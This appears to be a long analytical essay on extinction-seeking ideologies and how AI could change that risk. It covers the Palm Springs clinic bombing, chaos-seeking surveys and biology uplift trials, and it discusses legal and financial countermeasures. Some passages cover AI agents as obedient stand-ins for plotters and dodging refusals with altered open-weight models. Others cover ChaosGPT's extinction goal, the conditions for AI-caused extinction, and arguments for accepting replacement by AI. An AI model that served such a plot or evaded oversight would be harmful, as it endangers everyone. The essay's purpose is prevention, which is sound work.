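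Negative utilitarianism is the ethical view that reducing suffering matters more than, or instead of, increasing happiness. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart published a short objection to it. Smart imagined a ruler, the "benevolent world-exploder", with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none. If only suffering counts, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought that using it would be obviously wicked, and concluded that negative utilitarianism must be wrong.

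How much the objection matters depends on how heavily suffering counts relative to happiness. Suppose the rest of humanity's existence would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If the two count equally, extinction would destroy a balance of 990. If suffering counts 50 times as much, the balance is still 500. Extinction becomes an improvement only if suffering counts more than 100 times as much, or if happiness does not count at all. Someone with a moderate version of the view could therefore reject Smart's conclusion, at least if life contains far more happiness than suffering.

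Simon Knutsson replies in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that traditional utilitarianism has an equally ugly implication. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, total well-being would rise, so a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. The world-exploder is therefore not a reason to switch from negative to traditional utilitarianism. This seems a good answer to a utilitarian critic, but it does not answer people who think both killings are wrong and reject both theories.

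Other defenders point out that no real weapon would be instant, painless and certain to work. Suppose that success would prevent 100 units of suffering, while a failed attempt would add 5 by leaving injured and frightened survivors. With a 1% chance of success, the expected gain is 1 and the expected harm is 4.95, so even a strict negative utilitarian should not try. But at any chance above about 5%, the expected gain exceeds the expected harm. The reply therefore holds for now, but it would weaken if AI made an attempt more likely to succeed.

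Two further replies avoid this weakness. First, many people who give priority to reducing suffering also hold that killing people against their will is wrong, whatever it achieves. Second, killing all humans would leave wild animals to suffer without the only species that might one day find a way to help them.

When Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023, they knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. They included it because it offers a seemingly noble motive for killing everyone.

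### Why most antinatalists reject killing

Antinatalists believe that it is wrong to have children. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the best-known defence of this view, the philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists who misses it. He concludes that a person who is never born avoids pain and loses nothing.

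The argument does not apply to people who already exist, because they have something to lose. Benatar distinguishes between whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing, and holds that death usually harms the person who dies. He would welcome an extinction in which people stopped having children and the last generation died naturally, but not one caused by killing. Other antinatalists argue that nobody should impose life on another person, because nobody can consent to being born. Murder would violate the same principle of consent.

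Eulogies for Everyone's *Two Ways of Wanting the Future to Be Empty* (2026), an essay on a personal website, makes the distinction more generally. Antinatalism in its most defensible form is a claim about the act of creating new beings who can feel. Someone can accept that claim without thinking an empty world is a goal to pursue by any available means.

Two smaller movements go beyond antinatalism. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) explains that pro-mortalists think it is better for people to stop existing but oppose harming others. Efilists, whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, believe that exterminating every conscious creature is morally desirable. Efilism appeared online in the late 2000s around a few influencers. Its main Reddit forum, since banned, prohibited violent speech, but several prominent efilists have played down violence, justified it or called for it.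 Much of this hostility has targeted pregnant women.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people. The Intercept (2025) reported that the clinic stored its embryos elsewhere, so none were harmed.

The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises prosecutors' affidavit, which attributes the attack to Bartkus's pro-mortalist and antinatalist beliefs and describes these as the view that nobody should be born without their consent and that "non-existence is best". ASIS International reported that a website that seemed to be the bomber's also cited negative utilitarianism, although the FBI had not confirmed at the time who wrote it. If Bartkus wrote it, he is the first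 known attacker to name the theory that Smart had warned about.

Bartkus called himself a pro-mortalist, but Pozzoli classes him as an efilist because he hoped his attack would help to begin "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". He therefore wanted humans and every other feeling creature to go extinct, but he did not attempt to cause their extinction. His method depended on a human audience. He said in a recording that he wanted "to get people's attention", tried to livestream the bombing, and wrote a list of questions and answers for people who had never heard of efilism.

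Prosecutors also reported that, according to records from an AI chat application, Bartkus had used it to research explosives in January 2025, almost four months before the bombing. The affidavit does not establish how much this helped him. People built car bombs long before chatbots existed, and if the charges were true, he also had human help.

Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, 32, with sending Bartkus chemicals, and said he had stayed at Bartkus's house for two weeks while they ran "experiments" in the garage. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that the two had met in antinatalist forums. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, and Poland deported him. He died by suicide in a federal jail on 24 June 2025, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*, so the case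 never went to trial.

If the allegations are right, the case fits Trager and Zagorcheva's argument about suicide attackers. The threat of prison could not deter Bartkus, who planned to die, but his supplier apparently tried to escape arrest. The case also shows that someone who wants all life to end can find a willing partner online. Kallenborn and Ackerman were somewhat reassured that few ideologies could hold together a group seeking extinction, but efilism, though tiny, held two people together long enough to bomb a building.

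An earlier death suggests that the belief may be most dangerous to those who hold it. In April 2025, Bartkus's friend Sophie Tinney was fatally shot in her bed in Washington State. Prosecutors charged her boyfriend with murder, and one prosecutor told the court that Tinney might have persuaded him to shoot her, according to the Long Beach Post.

### What the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremism

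The FBI said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". That spring it had started to use a new category, nihilistic violent extremism, for people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". The term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager accused of murdering his parents as part of a plan to assassinate President Trump.

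Most of the cases since then have involved 764, an online network whose members blackmail children into sexual acts and self-harm. By December 2025, the FBI had more than 350 open investigations into 764 and similar groups, according to NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026) reports that one member received the network's longest sentence yet in August 2026. In October, Prasan Nepal, a 21-year-old who helped lead the network, pleaded guilty to conspiring to sexually exploit a child. The Department of Justice's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network ‘764’ Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026) describes the network's ideology as "chaos and societal destabilization".

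Bennett Clifford, an analyst of extremism, thinks the category of nihilistic violent extremism should be scrapped. In *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, Clifford (2026) argues that a nihilist with political goals is a contradiction in terms, because nihilists believe that nothing has a purpose. He says members of 764 mostly want sexual gratification and status among their peers, and that there is little evidence of any political aim. Other groups under the same label are neo-Nazis who want society to collapse so that white supremacists can take over. After the shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, several news outlets linked the attackers to nihilistic extremism, but the attackers' purported 75-page manifesto mentioned nihilism only once, as something to fight against.

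Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agree that the FBI's definition is poor but think there is a real phenomenon behind it. In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, they count at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 linked to online subcultures that admire killing for its own sake. Those incidents caused twice as many deaths as attacks by ideological extremists. The researchers classify Bartkus as ideological because he had a moral argument for what he did and called nihilists "sociopathic".

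Ware (2025), however, defends the label in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, arguing that it fits many recent attacks, including school shootings that officials would not usually count as terrorism. The label is also politically disputed. In *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein calls it a euphemism that draws attention away from far-right violence.

Clifford seems right that the category mixes people with very different aims, which matters a great deal when assessing who might seek extinction. Even the FBI's definition concerns the collapse of society, not human extinction, and most members of 764 do not seem to want either. The people who come closest are individuals such as the 15-year-old girl who killed two people and herself at a Wisconsin school in December 2024. She had written that humanity was "filth". Like the Columbine killers, who Torres thought would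 have pressed a doomsday button, she had a gun and a personal grievance but no plan to kill everyone. The FBI's hundreds of investigations into nihilistic extremism are therefore not evidence that hundreds of people are trying to end humanity.

The label may also reward the people it is meant to deter. Clifford has seen people with ties to 764 boast that the government now ranks them with Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Those who boast behave rather like Anchor, the simulated agent that sanctions failed to deter.

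### Thinkers who would let AI replace humanity

Some respected scientists and philosophers have argued that humans should accept, or even welcome, being succeeded by AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who later shared the Turing Award, urged people to prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google's co-founder Larry Page once accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital life.

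Sutton has defended the prediction in four steps. First, no single authority could make everyone in the world stop. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions. Third, researchers will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. If all four steps are right, succession is likely, but they do not show that it would be good or what would happen to humans.

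The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that it might be morally right for humans to leave the planet to artificial beings, who might have far better lives. The argument rests on the premise that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a fairly small sacrifice. Supporters add that parents do not usually want to live for ever at their children's expense, and that a mind should not count for less because it runs on silicon. Shiller accepts a conclusion that looks much like the replacement Knutsson used against traditional utilitarians.

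None of this is a plot to murder anyone. Most of these thinkers would be satisfied if people lived out their lives, had fewer children and handed over to machines they admired. They also want something to exist, whereas an extinction-seeker wants people gone. If AI could flourish alongside humans for ever, someone who cared only about the AI would have no reason to want humans dead, but Bartkus would still have had a reason to want that.

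Critics have good reasons to worry about AI succession. Billions of people have never agreed to it, and a few engineers cannot agree for them. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, so humanity might give way to machines that have no experiences, which would defeat the purpose even on Shiller's terms. A gradual handover could also turn violent if the machines tried to take land and energy before people were willing to give them up. Critch and Tsimerman list making way for AI as one motive in their story about deliberate extinction, but no real attacker is known to have acted on it.

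Carelessness is the more immediate concern. An engineer who thinks that replacement by AI would be acceptable has less reason to insist on being able to switch a system off. Sotala suggested in 2016 that some people might release an AI because they saw it as something like their child, and Moravec's title uses the same image. Such a person could cause extinction without wanting anyone dead, by giving up control of a program whose goals turned out to be incompatible with human survival.

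## Whether AI could replace the followers an extinction-seeker lacks

Guy Bartkus wanted all life to end, and as far as prosecutors could tell, only one person helped him bomb a clinic. Most people with such a wish probably find nobody. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect severe depression or trauma to lead some people to want a kind of murder-suicide of the whole species. Others might have delusions that something is ordering them to end the world, or follow a private belief system that makes sense only to them, and ideas like these rarely attract followers.

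This is why Kallenborn and Ackerman take some comfort in the fact that an attempt would probably need a group. That requirement keeps nearly everyone who wants extinction from making a serious attempt, though it does not reduce how many people want it.

AI could reduce an extinction-seeker's need for followers because an AI agent can work for a cause without believing in it. Asahara had to convince his followers that killing was merciful, and he locked up a doctor who wavered. Someone who used agents would not have to convert anyone. Agents have no lives to lose, so fear of dying would not make them desert or go to the police. Kallenborn and Ackerman allow for a "superempowered individual", whom technology makes as dangerous as a group.

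AI might also make human followers easier to find. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a speculative future in which persuasive AI makes it easy to recruit technically skilled people for mass-casualty attacks. That would ease the shortage of followers, but each additional recruit could also reveal the plot.

### Surveys of people who want chaos

Nobody has counted the people who want everyone dead. The closest large surveys measure a "need for chaos". *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines this as a wish to tear down the existing order and start afresh. Respondents rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These include "I think society should be burned to the ground", "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things", and one about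 fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, put these statements to 12,250 people in December 2018 and January 2019 and sorted the respondents into four groups.

| Group | Typical answers | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | Disagreed with nearly everything | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
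| Rebuilders | Leaned towards tearing down institutions, but not towards destruction for its own sake | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium chaos | Stayed near the middle of the scale | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High chaos | Agreed with every statement | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

The high-chaos group, at five per cent of American adults, is about 13 million people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 linked to subcultures that admire killing for its own sake. Even if a different member of the group had committed each one, that would be about one in 1.6 million members, and a mass shooting is far from an attempt to kill everyone.

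None of the seven statements is about everybody dying, and the one that comes closest leaves survivors to start again. Petersen and colleagues also think that people seek chaos mainly to gain status, because they feel marginalised and expect to do better in a fight than in a settled order. Someone with that motive needs other people to stay alive, because status depends on them. The behaviour that Petersen and colleagues studied was also fairly mild. Chaos-seekers were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, including politicians from their own party.

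Some of the answers may not be sincere. In the American and British samples, people in the medium group tended to admit that they did not take surveys seriously. Other people often agree with whatever they read, so Petersen and colleagues added two statements for which agreement meant rejecting chaos. The distribution of scores hardly changed, which suggests that this habit does not explain most of the result.

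Estimates of how common the need for chaos is depend on where researchers draw the line. An early version of the research, *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, reported that such motives had "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* (2025) gives about 15%, which matches the combined share of the rebuilders and the high-chaos group. But in a survey of 1,004 Americans, the average score was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

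Petersen and colleagues expect the need for chaos to appear when people who want to dominate others feel that they are losing status, so it could become more common in a bad decade and fade in an individual whose life improves. If a wish for extinction comes and goes in the same way, many people who wanted everyone dead at 19 would no longer want it at 24, and an AI that cut a five-year project to six months would give them less time to change their minds.

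### From 800 people to one who could do it

The surveys cannot show how many people have real intent, so any calculation has to start from a guess. Suppose that one person in ten million sincerely wants everyone dead and would work towards it. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. A city of ten million would have one on average, so even a group of five would probably have to meet online, where the police might find them too.

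If each of the 800 had a one in 10,000 chance of being able to make a serious attempt alone, the expected number of such people would be 0.08, and the chance that there was at least one would be about 8%. If AI raised each person's chance to one in 100, the expected number would be eight, the same hundredfold increase as in the earlier example based on Bostrom's residual.

The calculation assumes that someone who wants everyone dead is as likely as anyone else to have the skill to do it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned that AI would raise "the disturbed loner", who wants to kill but lacks the discipline or skill, to the level of a PhD virologist, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. In extracts published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026),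 he accepted evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, but thought that unskilled, disturbed individuals might gain the most from AI.

If he is right, the world has been safer than the example suggests, and AI would make a bigger difference. Suppose people with the intent are ten times less likely than others to have the skill. The expected number of capable people without AI then falls to 0.008. But if AI made one in 100 people with the intent capable, whatever their background, there would still be eight, a thousandfold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

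If they are instead ten times more likely to have the skill, the expected number without AI would be 0.8, and there would be a better than even chance that such a person is already alive. This could be the case if people who think a great deal about the state of the world are more likely to reach extreme conclusions about it. No known attempt has come close, which is weak evidence against this higher estimate.

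Data on education give no reason to assume that educated people don't want destruction. Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that people without degrees are generally more drawn to chaos, though more clearly among rebuilders than in the high-chaos group. But for millennial men with average personality scores, their model puts a larger share of graduates than non-graduates in the high-chaos group in all four countries, including 4% versus 1% in the United States and 16% versus 12% in Canada. These are uncertain estimates for small groups, and few degrees teach skills useful for mass murder.

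Discipline, which Amodei mentions, may matter more than education. Someone too disorganised to finish a course might also fail to complete a long project, even with brilliant advice. With a chatbot, they would still have to do the work themselves, but an agent could continue it after they lost interest.

### What novices have achieved with AI

The jump from one in 10,000 to one in 100 was an assumption, and experiments can test part of it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on a series of difficult laboratory tasks.

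Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), but those with AI tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

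This is far smaller than a hundredfold increase. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants were also unlike most of the 800 people in the example. Four-fifths were undergraduates, half studied a biological subject, and all had a fully equipped laboratory. Completing the tasks would not have enabled any of them to cause a catastrophe.

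One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result surprised most specialists and expert forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The author also warns that the trial might understate what AI can do, because many participants may have been slow to learn to use it well. For example, 40 per cent never showed the AI a picture of their work. Developers also released four new leading models during the trial, and the models used in it were well over a year old by December 2026.

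AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

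In many cases the AI models did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. This may be the most important result for an extinction-seeker hoping to replace a group, who would not have to become an expert if the AI could do the intellectual work alone. They would still need somebody to do the physical work, and the laboratory trial suggests that a beginner with an AI adviser is a poor substitute for a trained scientist.

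The forum post *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses* argues that researchers are studying the wrong people, because AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates produced better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. In its article, METR also calls for trials with experts, but expects them to be much harder to run.

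AI that helped only experts would reach fewer of the 800. If one in 1,000 of them had relevant training, and AI made only those people capable, the expected number of capable people would rise from 0.08 to 0.8, rather than to eight. That is still a tenfold increase, and it could come sooner.

AI developers have become more cautious since these trials. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns weapons that already exist in some form. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

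The higher threshold matters more for extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman think traditional methods are unlikely to produce a disease that could wipe out humanity. A model that helped someone repeat what others had done could therefore contribute to a terrible attack without making extinction much more likely.

### What an AI would need to finish the job

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

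They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world. They could not rule out extinction through disease or a deliberate change to the climate, but thought either would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The hardest people to kill would be those who cut themselves off as soon as they heard about the disease.

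According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep working after human society had collapsed.

An extinction-seeker can give an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity by typing a sentence. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent that ran on OpenAI's models, and gave it this goal. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried to enlist another AI agent, which refused. Nobody was hurt. It was probably a stunt, because the user had also told ChaosGPT to control humanity, which makes little sense if humanity is to be destroyed. Agents were so weak then that its failure is almost no evidence of what one could do now.

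The other three requirements are much harder to meet. The need for human help partly restores the filter, because some helpers might realise what the work was for and tell someone. They would not have to share the goal or even know about it, though, so the AI would not need an ideology to unite them. No program that ran on rented computers could meet the last requirement, because the computers would stop soon after the people who ran the power stations died.

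Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control could order some people to kill the others, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a reasonable criticism of a study about AI in general, but the scenario would not help a lone extinction-seeker much, because their program would start with no power over anyone and would have to avoid being noticed.

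### AI workers that refuse or report

Another difficulty, suggested by ChaosGPT's failed attempt at recruitment, is that an AI model may refuse to take part in mass murder. The company that runs the model may also close the user's account or call the police, since every instruction passes through its computers. An extinction-seeker who used such a model to replace human followers who might inform would therefore still risk being reported.

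Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on AI models' safeguards. In their study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses despite the safeguards. But the participants were answering set questions about biology, most of which a student might ask, and were using models from the first half of 2025. Their experience is weak evidence of how a current model would respond to someone who was plainly trying to kill everyone.

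Each person added to a conspiracy makes exposure more likely, but adding copies of one AI model would add little danger for the plotter, because the copies would tend to decide alike. In the earlier example, a plot of 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of informing, had a 12% chance of staying secret. If there were a 10% chance that a model would recognise the plot and refuse, the chance that none of its 20 copies would refuse could be close to 90%. For the same reason, a developer who taught the model to recognise such plots reliably would deprive the plotter of the whole workforce at once, whereas Asahara could lose one follower and carry on with the rest.

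The plotter could avoid both refusal and detection by running an altered open-weight model on their own computers, though this workforce would be less capable. Refusals and detection give developers a chance to stop the plot as long as only closed models can do a group's work. Once an open-weight model can do it too, the extinction-seeker's main problem will be finding people to do the physical work.

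## How attacks by organisations without human controllers could be prevented

No developer can cut off an organisation that runs on an open-weight model, so governments would need other ways to stop it. If nobody can punish a company without human controllers, as LoPucki argues, the law should forbid such companies and make them easy to find. But if removing the last human controller makes little difference, a ban will achieve little, and it would make more sense to pressure the people and businesses the organisation depends on, such as its founder, its bank and the owner of its computers.

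### Forbidding programs to run companies

Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend" their company laws if they disliked the idea of software controlling a company. LoPucki objects that Bayern never explained what the amendment would say, and that governments competing to sell company registrations would be reluctant to adopt it. In LoPucki's view, prevention would take four changes in the law:

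- rules on how developers program advanced AI, with checks that they have complied;
- a ban on programs controlling legal entities;
- a duty on every company to reveal the people who ultimately own or control it;
- automatic cooperation between countries to trace money in real time.

The ban depends on the duty to reveal owners, because officials cannot enforce it without knowing which companies are controlled by programs. The rules on programming could meet opposition because they might make AI-controlled weapons less effective. LoPucki warns that rich algorithmic entities could pay for political campaigns against all these changes, because American corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on elections.

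A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. This would not stop an algorithmic entity, because the company is the legal person and the program only makes its decisions. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is closer to LoPucki's ban because it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. But a company's internal management normally follows the law of the place where it is registered, so a program could use a company registered in another state.

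### Making companies name their owners

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, perhaps through a chain of other companies. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as a human being. If every company had to name one, an algorithmic entity would have to admit that it had none or name someone falsely. Investigators could then question the people named. LoPucki cites investigators' experience that hired front men usually confess when the police come after them.

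This reform would make it harder for a program to trade for years behind a respectable name, but almost every government that sells company registrations would have to cooperate. In 2018, LoPucki did not think the reform was viable. In Delaware, nobody involved in registering a company had to know who owned it. LoPucki filed a tax report there for a test corporation without naming a director, and the state still listed it as in good standing. Researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

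Bills to require disclosure had been before the US Congress for nearly a decade, and one forecast in 2016 gave the latest a 1% chance of passing. Yet the Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* reports that the duty to report took effect in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies, and that courts suspended and restored it several times over the following winter. It also reports that in March 2025 the Treasury announced it would no longer enforce the law against American companies and citizens, and issued an interim rule exempting them.

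The Treasury's financial-crimes office, FinCEN, made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already supplied. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. A Delaware company run by a program would not have to tell FinCEN who controlled it.

LoPucki was too pessimistic about Congress but right that disclosure would be hard to sustain. The dispute continues. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). The states say the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses and that FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027 (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against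 Trump Administration Rule* (2026)).

Bramwell's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defended the exemption as relief for millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The cost of reporting seems a weak objection because, according to LoPucki, most companies have a single beneficial owner and few have more than three. Privacy is a more serious objection. Center for Individual Rights' *Small Business Owners Ask Supreme Court to Hear Challenge to Orwellian Law* complains that the Act demands personal information from tens of millions of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

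Governments can partly meet this objection by limiting who sees the information. In 2022, the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to the general public, but it did not stop investigators from using them. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the Act does not, on its face, violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A small-business association had asked the Supreme Court to strike the Act down so that no future administration could apply it to American companies again (Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). The Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act in October 2026 (MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*), and a future administration could still apply it to those companies.

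Even a complete register would depend on companies answering honestly. The 2017 version of the bill did not require states to check what companies told them, and LoPucki thinks officials would have to verify identity documents and judge whether the person named could plausibly be in charge. Someone planning a massacre would lie, or would find the one willing person that Bayern described. But naming a real person would at least give the police someone to pressure.

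### Punishing the person who launches it

The threat of prison can deter an initiator only before the launch, so the law would have to make clear in advance what they could be punished for. This is hardest in the accountability gap, where the initiator set only a general goal and the program chose the crime. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that laws on conspirators and accomplices are poorly suited to crimes carried out without continuing human involvement.

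Schultz suggests that courts might treat an AI system as the agent of the people behind it, or hold its developers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent or carelessness. Strict liability would close the accountability gap, but it could send the maker of an open-weight model to prison for a bombing planned by a stranger. Schultz acknowledges that it would depart from the principle that people answer for their own choices.

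A narrower law could make it an offence to launch a program that controls money or property while deliberately leaving nobody able to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the initiator expected the program to do. The law would probably deter enthusiasts and people looking for a private income, whose programs might become violent by accident. It would do little to deter a terrorist who expected to die, and it would punish someone whose program only ran vending machines.

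Lawmakers have so far done more about civil claims. Since January 2026, California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously, but a victim still has to find someone to sue. Schultz warns that giving AI systems legal personhood might shield humans by letting them shift the blame onto machines. Argentina's bill would reduce that danger by requiring a human promoter, whose name prosecutors would at least know.

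Jonathan Hall, who reviews the United Kingdom's terrorism laws for the government, described how a chatbot posing as an Islamic State leader tried to recruit him. He wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* in January 2024 that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for the chatbot's words. He wanted new laws that could hold technology companies responsible in the worst cases. A company operated that chatbot and could switch it off, but an abandoned program might have no company to hold responsible.

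Several countries might also have to cooperate to prosecute a case. Schultz imagines an American in Romania who breaks into a computer in Bulgaria and uses it to extort money from an Italian on holiday in Malta. It is unclear where that crime took place, and a program with copies in ten countries would make the question harder.

### Making attacks fail

Deterrence by denial works whether or not the attacker can be punished. In the earlier worked example, an attack by an organisation without human controllers has a cost of 10 and a prize worth 100, so it is not worthwhile if its chance of success is below 10%. Guards and locks can reduce the chance of success below that level even if nobody knows that the attacker is a program.

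The people who own or run possible targets have to cooperate, and they cannot protect everything. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. A program would have the same reason to switch to an easier target. Protection therefore helps most for targets with few substitutes, such as nuclear weapons or laboratories that hold dangerous diseases.

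An organisation might also continue at a loss. With 200 to spend, it could make 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. It would lose 100 on average but have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A company seeking profit would have no reason to do this, but it might suit an initiator who had left the program a fortune and wanted one attack to succeed at any price. Stopping such an organisation requires taking away its money as well as protecting its targets.

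Ordinary security could do more to block sabotage than any other route to extinction, because sabotage might require no more skill than a bombing. Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend protecting projects such as asteroid-deflection missions most heavily when a delay would be disastrous. They also recommend backups, such as deflection missions tested by America's allies and more seed banks built by governments. They warn that a security alert could have the same effect as sabotage if it held up a mission that could not wait.

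### Cutting off money and computing power

Banks could detect an algorithmic entity even if the company register did not show it. According to Morrison Foerster, the August 2026 rule did not end a separate duty on American banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. However, FinCEN relaxed this duty in February. Banks now have to check only when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the information it gave, or when their own risk assessment calls for another check. A company could therefore lose its human controllers after opening an account, and the bank might not check again unless something made it suspicious.

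A bank can close an account without proving a crime, so it can act much faster than a court. But it can also be wrong, and the customer may never learn why the account was closed. Banks that fear penalties have closed the accounts of charities working in war zones, even though the charities had done nothing illegal. A right of appeal to a human official would help those customers and would put little burden on an honest company.

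Cloud providers could cut off an agent's computing power if they knew which customer to cut off. Bollinger and colleagues rate traffic to the companies that run the most capable models as a highly valuable sign of an uncontrolled agent, but only moderately feasible to monitor. The companies that can see this traffic are generally not the ones looking for dangerous AI. Bollinger and colleagues therefore propose formal arrangements for sharing data, and an international monitoring body that does not depend on AI developers. They concede that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case of an AI system outside human control.

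Such monitoring would also expose a great deal about ordinary customers. A monitoring body could reduce the intrusion by checking billing records and traffic volume before reading what anyone had written. It would still miss most of what an agent did on its own machines.

Partial measures can together remove the incentive to attack, even if no single measure does. Suppose that a successful attack is worth 100 to the organisation, and that an attempt costs 10 and has a 30% chance of success, for an expected gain of 20. Better security might cut the chance of success to 20%, and the loss of the organisation's bank account and cloud provider might raise the cost to 20. Either change alone would reduce the expected gain to 10, and both together would reduce it to zero.

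### Switching the system off

Shutting a program down can prevent only the attacks that have not yet happened. If a program planned one bombing a month for ten months, a shutdown after the second would prevent eight. If it planned a single catastrophic attack, the shutdown would have to happen before that attack.

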